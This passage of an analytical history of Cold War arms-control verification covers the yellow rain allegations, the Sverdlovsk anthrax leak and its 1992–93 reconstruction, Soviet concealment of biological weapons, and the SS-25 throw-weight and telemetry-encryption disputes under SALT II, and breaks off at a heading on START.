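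Some chemicals may also have been used. Meselson and Robinson make an exception for riot-control agents such as tear gas. Tucker mentions a 1969 memorandum by the American Joint Chiefs of Staff that described four incidents in which communist forces in Vietnam appeared to have used an unidentified incapacitating agent. A similar substance might explain some of the Laotian reports, but neither Haig nor anyone since has produced a sample.

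Katz and Singer made the most extensive attempt to reargue the charge, using 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks and scored each for its reliability and its support for three explanations. Deliberate attacks averaged 7.6 out of 10, natural causes 5.4 and fabrication 3.0. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemicals or toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but they could not identify the substance, the intention or the source. Katz had earlier told Meselson in an email, *BW Attribution Project* (2006), that she believed such an event had occurred, "even if not T2". In defending the charge, she and Singer thus gave up Haig's central claim that American scientists had identified the poison.

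Katz and Singer published their scores, so others can challenge the scores. Several of the blocks, including the attack reports, the Hmong interviews and the comparison with intelligence, depend heavily on the same refugees, so averaging the blocks counts the same testimony several times. Katz and Singer also decided that the attack reports gave no support to a natural explanation, although villagers who mistook bee showers for poison would have made the same kind of reports.

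Many Hmong object to how Americans have treated their testimony. In 2012 the American radio programme Radiolab interviewed Eng Yang, who described himself as a survivor of yellow rain, with his niece, the writer Kao Kalia Yang, translating. One host dismissed his account as "hearsay". The broadcast did not translate his remark that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like. Hillmer and Yang, who say they are agnostic about yellow rain, criticise the programme for leaving out Katz and Singer's work and for treating contamination at Minnesota as fact. Hillmer discloses that he put the producers in touch with the family.

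Their complaint about contamination is fair, but they are less convincing when they say that only anecdotes support the idea that Hmong people mistook bee droppings for poison. Both Meselson's group and the State-Defense team showed droppings to refugees who reported attacks, and on several occasions the refugees identified them as the poison. Akratanakul, a bee researcher, said he had never noticed such deposits before the controversy. None of this disproves Hmong accounts of illness and death, and the Americans who collected the testimony were responsible for much of its weakness. The leader of the largest Hmong camp told the State-Defense team that he did not know whether gas or bees explained the stories, and that he would like them to find out.

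### How much proof a charge needs

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker in 1996 that in intelligence matters "the world is not a courtroom". He thought the evidence might not have been enough to "convict" the Soviet Union but was enough to justify public concern. He argued that thousands of people could have died if the government had waited for scientific proof, and that a rigid standard would let future violators escape any penalty. Administration officials believed their pressure had worked, because reports of lethal attacks fell sharply in 1983. Meselson answered that false reports would also have declined once interviewers stopped accepting them uncritically.

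Meselson and his colleagues objected that officials had skipped their own normal procedures and announced a hypothesis as a conclusion. They did not dispute that governments sometimes have to act on uncertain evidence. Some checks would have taken time, since the Army laboratory did not have a trichothecene test it trusted until October 1982. Other checks were quick, since an ordinary microscope could have revealed the pollen in 1979 and Wilde's medical report was available six months before Haig spoke in Berlin. Feith's argument justifies acting before all the evidence is in, but it does not justify skipping easy checks.

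Tucker proposes two standards of proof. To voice concern or ask for an inspection, a government should need only a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that a violation is more likely than not. To persuade other countries to punish a violator, it should need something close to the proof required in a criminal trial. In both cases, any remaining doubt should come from the limits of careful work and not from sloppy methods. *Weapons of War or Ravages of Nature* (1992), a commentary, points out that no single standard can minimise both false alarms and missed violations.

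The American request for a United Nations investigation in 1980 fits Tucker's first purpose. The investigators could not enter Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan, and in 1982 they reported that the allegations remained unproven but that they could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. Haig's charge is harder to place, because he went well beyond voicing concern but was not seeking formal sanctions. Beecher (1982) reported in the Boston Globe that Haig was accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of a "genocidal campaign". Such a public accusation is already a punishment, so it should have met a standard much closer to Tucker's second.

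Tucker left the case open in 2001, calling the use of toxins a "mystery" and noting that Soviet archives and much American intelligence remained closed. He argued that anyone relying on secret evidence now had the burden of proof. Meselson and Robinson concluded in 2008 that, apart from riot-control agents, nobody had used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia. Their case on toxin warfare is stronger. Hundreds of attacks with rockets and shells should have left debris, and many tonnes of poison would have required factories and people to run them. The Soviet Union had a huge secret biological weapons programme, but no later evidence has shown that it included trichothecenes. Kenneth Alibek, a former senior official in that programme, could not imagine that they were produced on a large scale without his knowledge, though he did not know every part of the Soviet system. Tucker's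 caution is more persuasive about the occasional use of some unidentified chemical, which would have left much less evidence.

### The unpublished negatives

Governments were slower to publish negative results than positive ones. In June 1982 a British minister told Parliament that the government believed chemical weapons, probably including these toxins, had been used. Porton tested its samples between March 1982 and September 1984 and found no trichothecenes, but the government did not report this to Parliament until May 1986. In the meantime, some American officials suggested that Britain was hiding evidence of toxin warfare to protect its relations with Moscow.

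The State-Defense team reported in November 1985 that information about yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The US government never published this finding, and outsiders learned of it through Freedom of Information Act requests. A Senate committee did not receive the full count of Army samples that tested negative, 251, until 1992.

The administration, meanwhile, expressed no doubt in its compliance reports. In the January 1984 report, it graded the biological and toxin weapons charge more firmly than the charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was visible in satellite photographs. The firmer grade also covered the real Soviet biological weapons programme, but the administration did not qualify the toxin charge separately, even though British scientists had found the pollen two years earlier. It repeated the charge in 1987, after the State-Defense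 team had finished its work. At his 1991 confirmation hearing as CIA director, Robert Gates admitted that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false". The government has made no such admission about Laos or Cambodia.

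## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979

Besides yellow rain, the American charge that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention concerned an outbreak of anthrax in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of livestock, that people can catch through the skin, the gut or the lungs. American officials said, correctly, that spores had escaped from a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and by 1988 its account had persuaded some of the scientists who had discredited the yellow rain charge.

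### The inquiry of 1980

In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first reports to reach the West, describing a germ accident and thousands of deaths. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to trace how American agencies reacted. That October the CIA had an émigré's report of 40 to 60 deaths, but it thought the evidence too weak to blame an illegal store of weapons. Analysts then re-examined satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military installation in the city, and a visit by Defence Minister Ustinov.

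By March 1980 most of the agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active biological warfare programme at the site. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* (1980) records that only the department dissented. The department agreed that the accident pointed to biological warfare stocks, but did not agree that anyone had shown current production.

The Convention had no inspectors, so the United States could only ask the Soviet Union about the outbreak. The Soviet foreign ministry answered on 20 March, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. It confirmed an outbreak of anthrax, attributed it to natural causes and denied that the Convention had anything to do with it. It also complained that the question seemed meant to cast doubt on the treaty. The United States proposed confidential talks between medical and veterinary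 specialists. By the end of the month, the Carter administration had decided to reject the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, as Beecher (1980) reported in *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*. In August, American officials still called the Soviet replies unsatisfactory, and Sverdlovsk remained closed to foreigners.

### What each explanation predicted

The two explanations made different predictions, so evidence from the city could in principle decide between them.

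| | Tainted meat | Spores in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Form of disease | Mostly intestinal, with some skin cases among people who handled animals | Inhalational, with the main damage in the chest |
| Timing | New cases for as long as people ate the meat | One exposure, then cases that tail off |
| Location | Wherever people bought and ate the meat, often several in one household | Wherever people were when the cloud passed, in a strip downwind |
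| Animals | Sick before the people | Sick at about the same time, also downwind |

The form of the disease would have been especially strong evidence of the outbreak's source. Natural anthrax in people is almost always a skin infection, and the review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) treats inhalational cases as a reason for suspicion. But Soviet officials controlled the autopsy findings and the victims' addresses.

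Outsiders knew roughly how long the outbreak had lasted, and this misled both sides. Specialists believed, from very little human data, that inhaled anthrax made people ill within two to six days. A release at the start of April should therefore have caused its last case about a week later, but people kept dying for nearly two months. American analysts kept their theory of a release by proposing a second wave of victims, who had eaten meat from animals infected by the spores.

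The CIA asked Meselson, who later investigated yellow rain, to review the evidence. He noticed that the intelligence reports contained no sign of the intestinal anthrax that a second wave would have caused. He concluded that the sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them, might be unreliable. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 added to his doubts by saying he had seen nothing unusual. Meselson had found a real flaw in the American theory, but it came from the mistaken estimate of two to six days. With a correct estimate, the theory would not have needed a second wave.

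### The physicians' presentations of 1988

Meselson began asking for access to Sverdlovsk in 1983. Soviet officials instead invited him to Moscow in 1986 to meet four physicians who had gone to the city to deal with the outbreak. He told American officials afterwards that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together" and that he wanted to find out whether it was true. The State Department said that he had not pursued "tough questions".

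In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet physicians to present their account of the outbreak in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They described 96 cases between 4 April and 18 May 1979, of which 79 were intestinal and 17 affected the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. They said the source was an outbreak among livestock south of the city that had begun in late March. They showed autopsy data, and veterinarians had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He and three other Americans who attended the meetings later recalled thinking that the Soviet account was plausible but needed more epidemiological and autopsy evidence.

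American intelligence was not persuaded that the outbreak was food poisoning. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum to the CIA's deputy director, pointed out that two-thirds of the victims in the Soviet figures were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case, although families eat together. Einsel thought a workplace accident fitted these figures much better. The Soviet physicians' explanation was that the head of the household got the largest portion of meat and that drinking had given many men ulcers or gastritis. That might explain why more men fell ill, but it hardly explains why no household had a second case.

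The number of cases also made the Soviet account look odd. A Pentagon pamphlet attached to the memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union had about 17 intestinal cases in a normal year, and that skin infections outnumbered them by about 40 to 1. Sverdlovsk had supposedly had 79 intestinal cases in six weeks and only 17 skin infections. But inhalational anthrax was rarer still, with about eight expected cases a year, so the figures did not make the American account more likely.

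The Soviet account was persuasive partly because so much of it was true. The outbreak, the dates and the sick livestock were real, and the number of deaths was nearly right. In 1979 the local authorities put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and they burned meat seized at checkpoints, so residents could have confirmed parts of the story. Only the claimed route of infection, contaminated meat, was false. Some of the physicians may have believed this explanation. Olga Yampolskaya, who had worked in the intensive care unit for the victims and met Meselson in Moscow, later co-wrote the study that disproved it. Sharper questioning might not have exposed the deception, because witnesses who believed the false explanation could have defended it with real records.

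The American account was right about the main point but wrong about much of the detail. The Pentagon pamphlet, published in 1986, said that a pressurised system had probably exploded and released as much as 10 kilograms of spores. It mentioned reports of hundreds of deaths within ten days and of 1,000 or more cases. It also cited "total military control" of the response as evidence against the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat, though later investigators found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the public health measures. A sceptic who checked these claims would have had good reason to doubt the conclusion, and Meselson had also just seen the same agencies get yellow rain wrong. But the first suspicions about Sverdlovsk came from émigrés, satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which were much more independent of one another than the evidence for yellow rain.

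### Graves, a diary and the wind

The official story began to change after the Soviet Union broke up. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the military and the KGB had lied to him. In February 1992 he told President Bush that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause".

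Yeltsin offered no details. The head of the committee he had set up to oversee chemical and biological disarmament then publicly doubted that the infection had come from the military facility. The Russian government had contradicted itself, so establishing the source of the outbreak still required evidence from the city.

Meselson finally took a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials said that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled to compensate their families. The team checked the list against grave markers in a part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, notes from 42 autopsies, and hospital lists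 of about 110 patients. Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. The team dropped three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. That left 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

The interviews were especially valuable because they showed where people had spent their days. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. When they mapped these people by probable daytime location, 57 fell in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip.

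Five men who lived and worked elsewhere helped to fix the date. They had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, a diary confirmed, and the men went home every evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day that week. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Weather records from the city's airport, which the team obtained from an archive in Colorado, show that in those few days the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed wind from that direction.

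Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from Compound 19. The earliest deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April. Some papers mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the team found no record that either had anthrax. This removed most of the support for the Soviet claim that the animals had fallen ill first.

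People and sheep fell ill along a single line that matched the wind on the day the reservists arrived. Bad meat could have caused a cluster of cases in one district, but it could not explain this pattern. If everyone was infected on 2 April, some victims had carried the spores for about six weeks before becoming ill. Experiments on monkeys, some from the 1950s, had already shown that this was possible. Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*.

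Twelve years of argument from a distance had not produced comparable evidence. The KGB could confiscate hospital files, but it had left the graves, the families' memories and a reservist's diary, and it had no control over a weather archive in Colorado. The team did not inspect Compound 19 or interview its residents. It needed access to the city, where it could collect evidence that nobody had prepared for it.

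### Tissue, genome and continued denial

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had taken part in the 1979 autopsies and had kept preserved organs and tissue. With Yampolskaya and an American pathologist, David Walker, they re-examined samples from 42 victims. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that all 42 had bleeding lymph nodes in the chest, but only nine had them in the abdomen. This pattern points strongly to infection through the lungs.

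Genuine autopsy data from the same tissue could also have supported the meat story. The abstract of *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reports bleeding lesions in the gut in 39 of the 42 cases. The pathologists concluded that most or all of these lesions came from bacteria spreading through the blood. Someone who saw pictures of the damaged intestines without the chest findings could easily have concluded that the infection began in the gut.

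The Russian military went on denying responsibility. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior defence ministry official, said that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims and that a single release could not explain this. He also said that nobody on the base had fallen ill. He had run a computer analysis of three explanations, and sabotage intended to discredit the institute scored highest.

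His claim about the base was false, since the government's list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19. Another Russian objection was that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the compound than further away. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it drifts. By their calculation, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only four. They could not explain why none of the victims was under 24.

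The claim about four strains took longer to test. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced bacterial DNA from two of the victims. They found no mixture of strains and no sign of genetic engineering, and the genome was consistent with an ordinary Russian strain. Other victims could still have carried a mixture, and the genome does not show what the laboratory intended to use the bacteria for.

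### How much escaped

An accident at a military laboratory would not necessarily have meant a violation, because the Convention allowed small quantities of anthrax for protective work. Russian officials said that Compound 19 had been developing a vaccine. The amount released therefore mattered, because a laboratory testing vaccines would not have kept kilograms of spores.

The 1994 study estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range is wide because nobody knows how likely a very small dose is to infect a person, and two reasonable assumptions led to estimates that differed by a factor of 150. American weapons specialists thought even the upper figure was absurdly low. William Patrick, who had spent more than 30 years in biological weapons research, said that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented the estimate. They believed that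 pounds of spores must have escaped.

The study left the question of legality open because the work at the compound and the cause of the leak "remained to be learned". Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme's civilian branch, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline, an American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. His account is consistent with the map of cases, the wind direction and Yeltsin's admission, but no outside inspector has confirmed it at the site.

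### The programme behind the accident

Alibek was the second important defector. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, directed an institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. He described Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet government had set up in the 1970s, as the Convention was coming into force, to hide biological weapons research and production. After the accident in Sverdlovsk, the government built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Wampler and Blanton put its capacity at 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. They conclude that the Reagan administration's charges, which many scientists had thought exaggerated, had understated the problem.

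Because of Soviet secrecy, the violation was partly missed. The United States had correctly found a breach, but it did not know how large the programme was and could not convince enough others to force an investigation. The British and American governments had collected a great deal of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), it took Pasechnik to bring the matter to their leaders' attention. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person to take part in all the inspections that followed.

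Soviet leaders knew that Pasechnik could expose them and decided to keep lying about the outbreak. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes the internal papers. A December 1989 memorandum records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that an investigation was under way. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict earlier statements that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the ministry withdrew what it now called "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

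The British and American ambassadors protested about the Soviet biological weapons programme in May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Gorbachev a highly selective and misleading history of it. In August Foreign Minister Shevardnadze met Secretary of State Baker with talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze had admitted the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar less than a year earlier, but the radar was never finished, while the weapons programme was still running and the military was determined to protect it.

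### The inspections of 1991–1994

Under this pressure, Gorbachev agreed to let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The two sides spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Officials kept the visitors out of some laboratories by claiming those rooms were under quarantine. At one institute, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. Alibek was on the Soviet side during these visits and confirmed after he defected that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors.

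Russia promised more after the Soviet collapse. In September 1992 it signed a joint statement with the United States and Britain, reproduced in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia said it had ended offensive research, and it agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow. But the three governments left visits to military sites for a working group to negotiate.

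British and American teams visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. They found large production capacity in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. Kelly says this confirmed the earlier intelligence but provided no "smoking gun", since every site could also have served peaceful purposes. Defining a site was a constant problem because some plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. The Russian hosts would open these only if the visitors gave up other visits.

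Kelly thinks the demand for reciprocity weakened the process from the start, because it let Moscow shift attention to the West. Russian teams visited three American facilities and one British one in early 1994. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. In Kelly's view, the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of a verification protocol for the Convention in 2001.

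A UK minister told Parliament in 1999 that the working group had met in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that autumn. The American and British governments had given confidential accounts of their own past weapons programmes, and both thought the account Russia gave in Moscow fell far short. The three governments never agreed on access to the military laboratories, where the most important work had taken place.

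By then, the American and British governments had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed, and neither wanted to put much political effort into the inspections. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state about the process and received no reply. Six years later, Kelly wrote that the military part of the programme was still concealed.

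## The SS-25 missile and coded test data

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile, in February 1983, and disagreed with the United States about whether it was new. The Soviet Union had already named another missile as the one new type that SALT II allowed it, and said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. To check this, American analysts needed accurate figures for the SS-13, which the Soviet government held, and radio data from the SS-25's test flights, much of which Soviet engineers had encrypted.

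### The 5% rule

The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, barred both countries from testing or deploying any type of intercontinental missile that had not flown by 1 May 1979, except for one new "light" type each. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing missiles in its number of stages, in the type of fuel (solid or liquid) used in any stage, or by more than 5% in any one of length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

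Throw-weight is roughly a missile's payload. The treaty defined it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads back through the atmosphere; the device that aims and releases them, often called a bus; and any decoys or other aids for getting past defences.

The Carter administration had first wanted to ban almost all changes to existing missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both the Pentagon and the Soviet side objected because they had improvements planned. The negotiators settled on a 5% limit because smaller changes would be hard to detect from a distance. The Soviet delegation then proposed restricting only increases in size, and American analysts suspected that it wanted room for a new, smaller missile. The final text covered both increases and decreases, with an exception for missiles that became lighter because they carried fewer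 reentry vehicles or decoys.

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with multiple warheads, and declared it its one new type. It first tested the SS-25 on 8 February 1983. The SS-25's mobile launcher was not a breach, since the treaty's ban on deploying such launchers was in a protocol due to expire at the end of 1981. Both the SS-25 and the SS-13 had three solid-fuel stages, so the argument was about size and weight. According to a State Department summary, the United States rejected the Soviet claim because the two missiles differed in throw-weight.

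### The missing baseline

SALT II's agreed data base listed only the numbers of launchers, bombers and air-launched missiles, not the dimensions or weight of any missile. For the one new type of missile the treaty permitted, each country had to tell the other the date of the 25th launch, or of the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. Later versions could not differ by more than 5% from the missile's values at that point. Both sides could therefore observe the tests that set the baseline. For a missile first flown in 1965, however, the United States had only the data its sensors had collected at the time.

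The Soviet government argued that those sensors had been poor and that the Americans had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight. The Federation's analysts agreed that the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's weights. American officials conceded in 1983 that they did not know enough about the missile to make a direct accusation. The SS-25 also had a bus, whose weight counted towards its throw-weight, while the SS-13 had none.

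Whether better figures for the SS-13 could have cleared the SS-25 depends on how large the gap was. The public report of January 1984 gave no weights for either missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM*, a later summary of the missile's history, reports an American contention that the SS-25 had twice the throw-weight of the SS-13. If E is the American estimate for the SS-13, the SS-25's throw-weight was then 2E, and the 5% rule would have allowed it only if the SS-13's true throw-weight was at least

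2E / 1.05 ≈ 1.9E

The Americans would have had to underestimate the old missile by nearly half. Their data were incomplete, but an error that large seems unlikely. If the real gap had been 10 or 15%, the Soviet objection would have been much stronger.

The administration called the SS-25 a "probable" violation in January 1984 and a violation a year later. The White House directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (February 1985) cited "convincing evidence" from two years of SS-25 tests. But the Soviet objection concerned the SS-13, and more SS-25 tests could not improve the data on that older missile. The firmer finding was justified only if no plausible error in the SS-13 data could explain the gap.

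### The weight of the warhead

The administration's second argument applied even if the SS-25 was an existing type. On an existing type of missile with a single reentry vehicle and a bus, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This left no room for a second reentry vehicle of the same weight, so neither side could quickly turn single-warhead missiles into multiple-warhead ones. The Reagan Library report of January 1984 found that the SS-25 broke this rule too, based on "the one test for which data are available".

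American intelligence had reportedly estimated that the reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50% of the throw-weight. The Soviets replied that the true share was above 50%, and implied that the test flights had carried a lighter instrument package instead of the real reentry vehicle. With so few tests, the Americans could not rule this out.

However, this reply made the Soviet claim about the SS-13 harder to defend. Suppose the payload in a test weighed 100 units, of which the reentry vehicle was 45 and everything else 55. The real reentry vehicle would have to weigh 55 to make up half of the payload, which would bring the total to 110. The SS-25's true throw-weight would then be 10% higher than the Americans had measured, and further from their figure for the SS-13. If the reentry vehicle's measured share was 40%, the increase would be 20%.

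The Federation's analysts thought the issue had little military importance. Even if the reentry vehicle made up only 40% of the throw-weight, the missile probably couldn't have carried a second one and the equipment to aim it. They also noted that many American defence experts wanted both countries to move towards single-warhead mobile missiles, because these are hard to destroy in a first strike and less threatening to the other side.

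### Which channels?

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to engineers on the ground, typically on 40 to 60 channels. These measurements, called telemetry, include speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and the moment each warhead separates. A foreign listener who can read the right channels can work out the missile's weights. For example, if fuel consumption gives a good estimate of the engine's thrust, dividing the thrust by the acceleration gives the mass.

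SALT II allowed each side to encode its telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The CIA had wanted a complete ban on encryption, but that would have restricted American tests too, and the United States had encrypted data from some shorter-range missiles and one intercontinental missile. American negotiators were also reluctant to discuss telemetry in detail, because they might reveal how much Soviet telemetry the United States could read. Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were after military secrets.

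The two governments tried to define the clause by example. Soviet engineers had heavily encrypted two tests of another missile, the SS-18, on 29 July and 21 December 1978. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote in a note that the treaty should ban encryption that impeded verification, as it had on those two dates. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, accepted the note, but his government would not directly acknowledge that similar encryption would be a violation. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, the Soviet side said that information about anything the treaty limited must not be encrypted. But according to a staff report that accompanied the treaty, there were still "no agreed criteria" for deciding when missing data could impede verification.

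From 1981 the Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from its new missiles. Published estimates of the encrypted share ranged from 30 to 98%, and a list of charges in the Congressional Record put it at 95 to 100%. These percentages are weak evidence of compliance or violation, because the Soviet Union could break the treaty by encrypting only the few channels that reveal a missile's weights, or encrypt most of the data and still leave those channels readable.

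The Reagan administration hesitated for months before raising the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, reportedly because it feared legitimizing a treaty it disliked. When it did in 1983, the Soviets answered that their encryption was not impeding verification. According to officials who described the exchange privately, the Soviets also offered to discuss the subject if the Americans said which channels they needed. The Americans replied that the Soviets already knew and that further discussion was unnecessary.

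To prove a violation, the United States would have had to identify the missing data and explain why its radars, ships and satellites could not supply the same information. That would have revealed to Soviet engineers which channels the Americans understood and what their other sensors could not measure. Listing the necessary channels would also have implied that the Soviet Union could encrypt the rest. But if the United States refused to name any channels, the Soviet Union could keep saying that nobody had shown it what was wrong.

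The Federation's analysts urged the administration to name the channels anyway, arguing that this would reveal little because the Soviet Union was already encrypting them. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the list would still have shown where American sensors were weak. The American refusal was also less unreasonable than it sounds, because the treaty limited launch-weight and throw-weight, and Soviet engineers knew better than anyone which of their channels revealed these. They also had the two flights of 1978 as examples. The Federation's analysts themselves concluded that the encryption charge was probably justified.

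In its two main findings, the administration said that it had convincing evidence about the SS-25, but also that encryption during the same tests was impeding verification. Both could be true, since encryption can hide some measurements and leave others available. But the administration needed to explain why it had become more certain despite the missing data it complained of, and the published findings did not.

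### How loose were the terms?

The Federation's analysts argued that most of the alleged violations were at the fringes of the treaties, where wording was vague and evidence inconclusive. They thought the Soviet Union had probably planned the SS-13 loophole during the negotiations, and that the SS-25 broke the spirit of the limit. But they would not call it a violation unless the United States could show a difference of more than 5%. They also blamed American drafting, because the negotiators could have listed the missiles each side was allowed to modernise.

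Their judgement was not always reliable. In the same analysis, they concluded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant to guide anti-satellite weapons, when it was for early warning. They were right that the rule on the SS-25 lacked a baseline, but wrong to treat the whole rule as unprovable, because a large enough difference between the two missiles would have broken it under any reasonable estimate of the SS-13.

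They had a better case on the SS-16, a missile that SALT II banned by name. That ban did not depend on the 5% test, but the two governments could still disagree about what counted as "deploying" a missile. The Soviet Union kept leftover SS-16s in a warehouse at its Plesetsk test centre, along with a few launchers that could fire them. In March 1983 the Defense Department told a senator in writing that it did not believe SS-16s were operational there. Ten months later the administration reported a "probable violation". The Federation's analysts knew of no new evidence that would explain the change.

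The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* reported that in October 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-25 and called this "an unquestionable violation". In December a second White House directive, also titled *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), treated the deployment as a further violation. It also charged that the Soviet Union had concealed which launcher belonged to the missile during tests. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the December charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

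### Violating an unratified treaty

By the time the SS-25 flew, SALT II was only a politically binding commitment. Reagan stated the American side of this commitment on 31 May 1982, when he said the United States would "refrain from actions which undercut" the SALT agreements "so long as the Soviet Union shows equal restraint" (quoted in SIPRI, 1985).

"Undercut" is a looser word than "violate". A government could argue that one single-warhead missile outside the 5% limit did not undercut a treaty meant mainly to cap whole nuclear forces. The administration instead held the Soviet Union to each clause, as if the treaty were in force. Voluntary safety frameworks at AI companies leave similar room for argument.

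Even the administration could not always say which limits applied. In its December 1985 directive it accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a cap of 2,504 missile launchers and bombers. SALT II contains no such cap. It set a limit of 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981, but those reductions depended on ratification. The figure of 2,504 is the number the Soviet Union declared when it signed:

1,398 land-based launchers + 950 submarine launchers + 156 bombers = 2,504

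The administration had sensibly inferred that a country observing the treaty should at least not go above its starting point, but it was charging a violation of a limit that the treaty did not contain.

A breach of this kind gave the United States a reason to stop observing the limits itself, but no legal claim. At first it kept to them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported that in December 1985 the administration alleged nine violations but still promised to honour SALT II after it expired on 31 December. When Reagan gave up the limits on 27 May 1986, he mainly blamed Soviet noncompliance, but his administration also planned two new intercontinental missiles, the MX and the Midgetman, and the treaty allowed only one. It is therefore hard to tell how much the Soviet violations influenced the decision and how much they were used to justify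 it.

The Standing Consultative Commission held a special session that July at the Soviet government's request. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, Reagan (1987) says the United States promised not to deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union if the threat did not change significantly. The United States also invited the Soviet Union to join a new arrangement of mutual restraint, but the Soviet Union refused. On 28 November the United States deployed its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding SALT II's combined limit of 1,320 on such bombers and multiple-warhead missiles. The detailed findings in the March 1987 report left out SALT II because Reagan considered the treaty "behind us".

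### Telemetry and throw-weight under START

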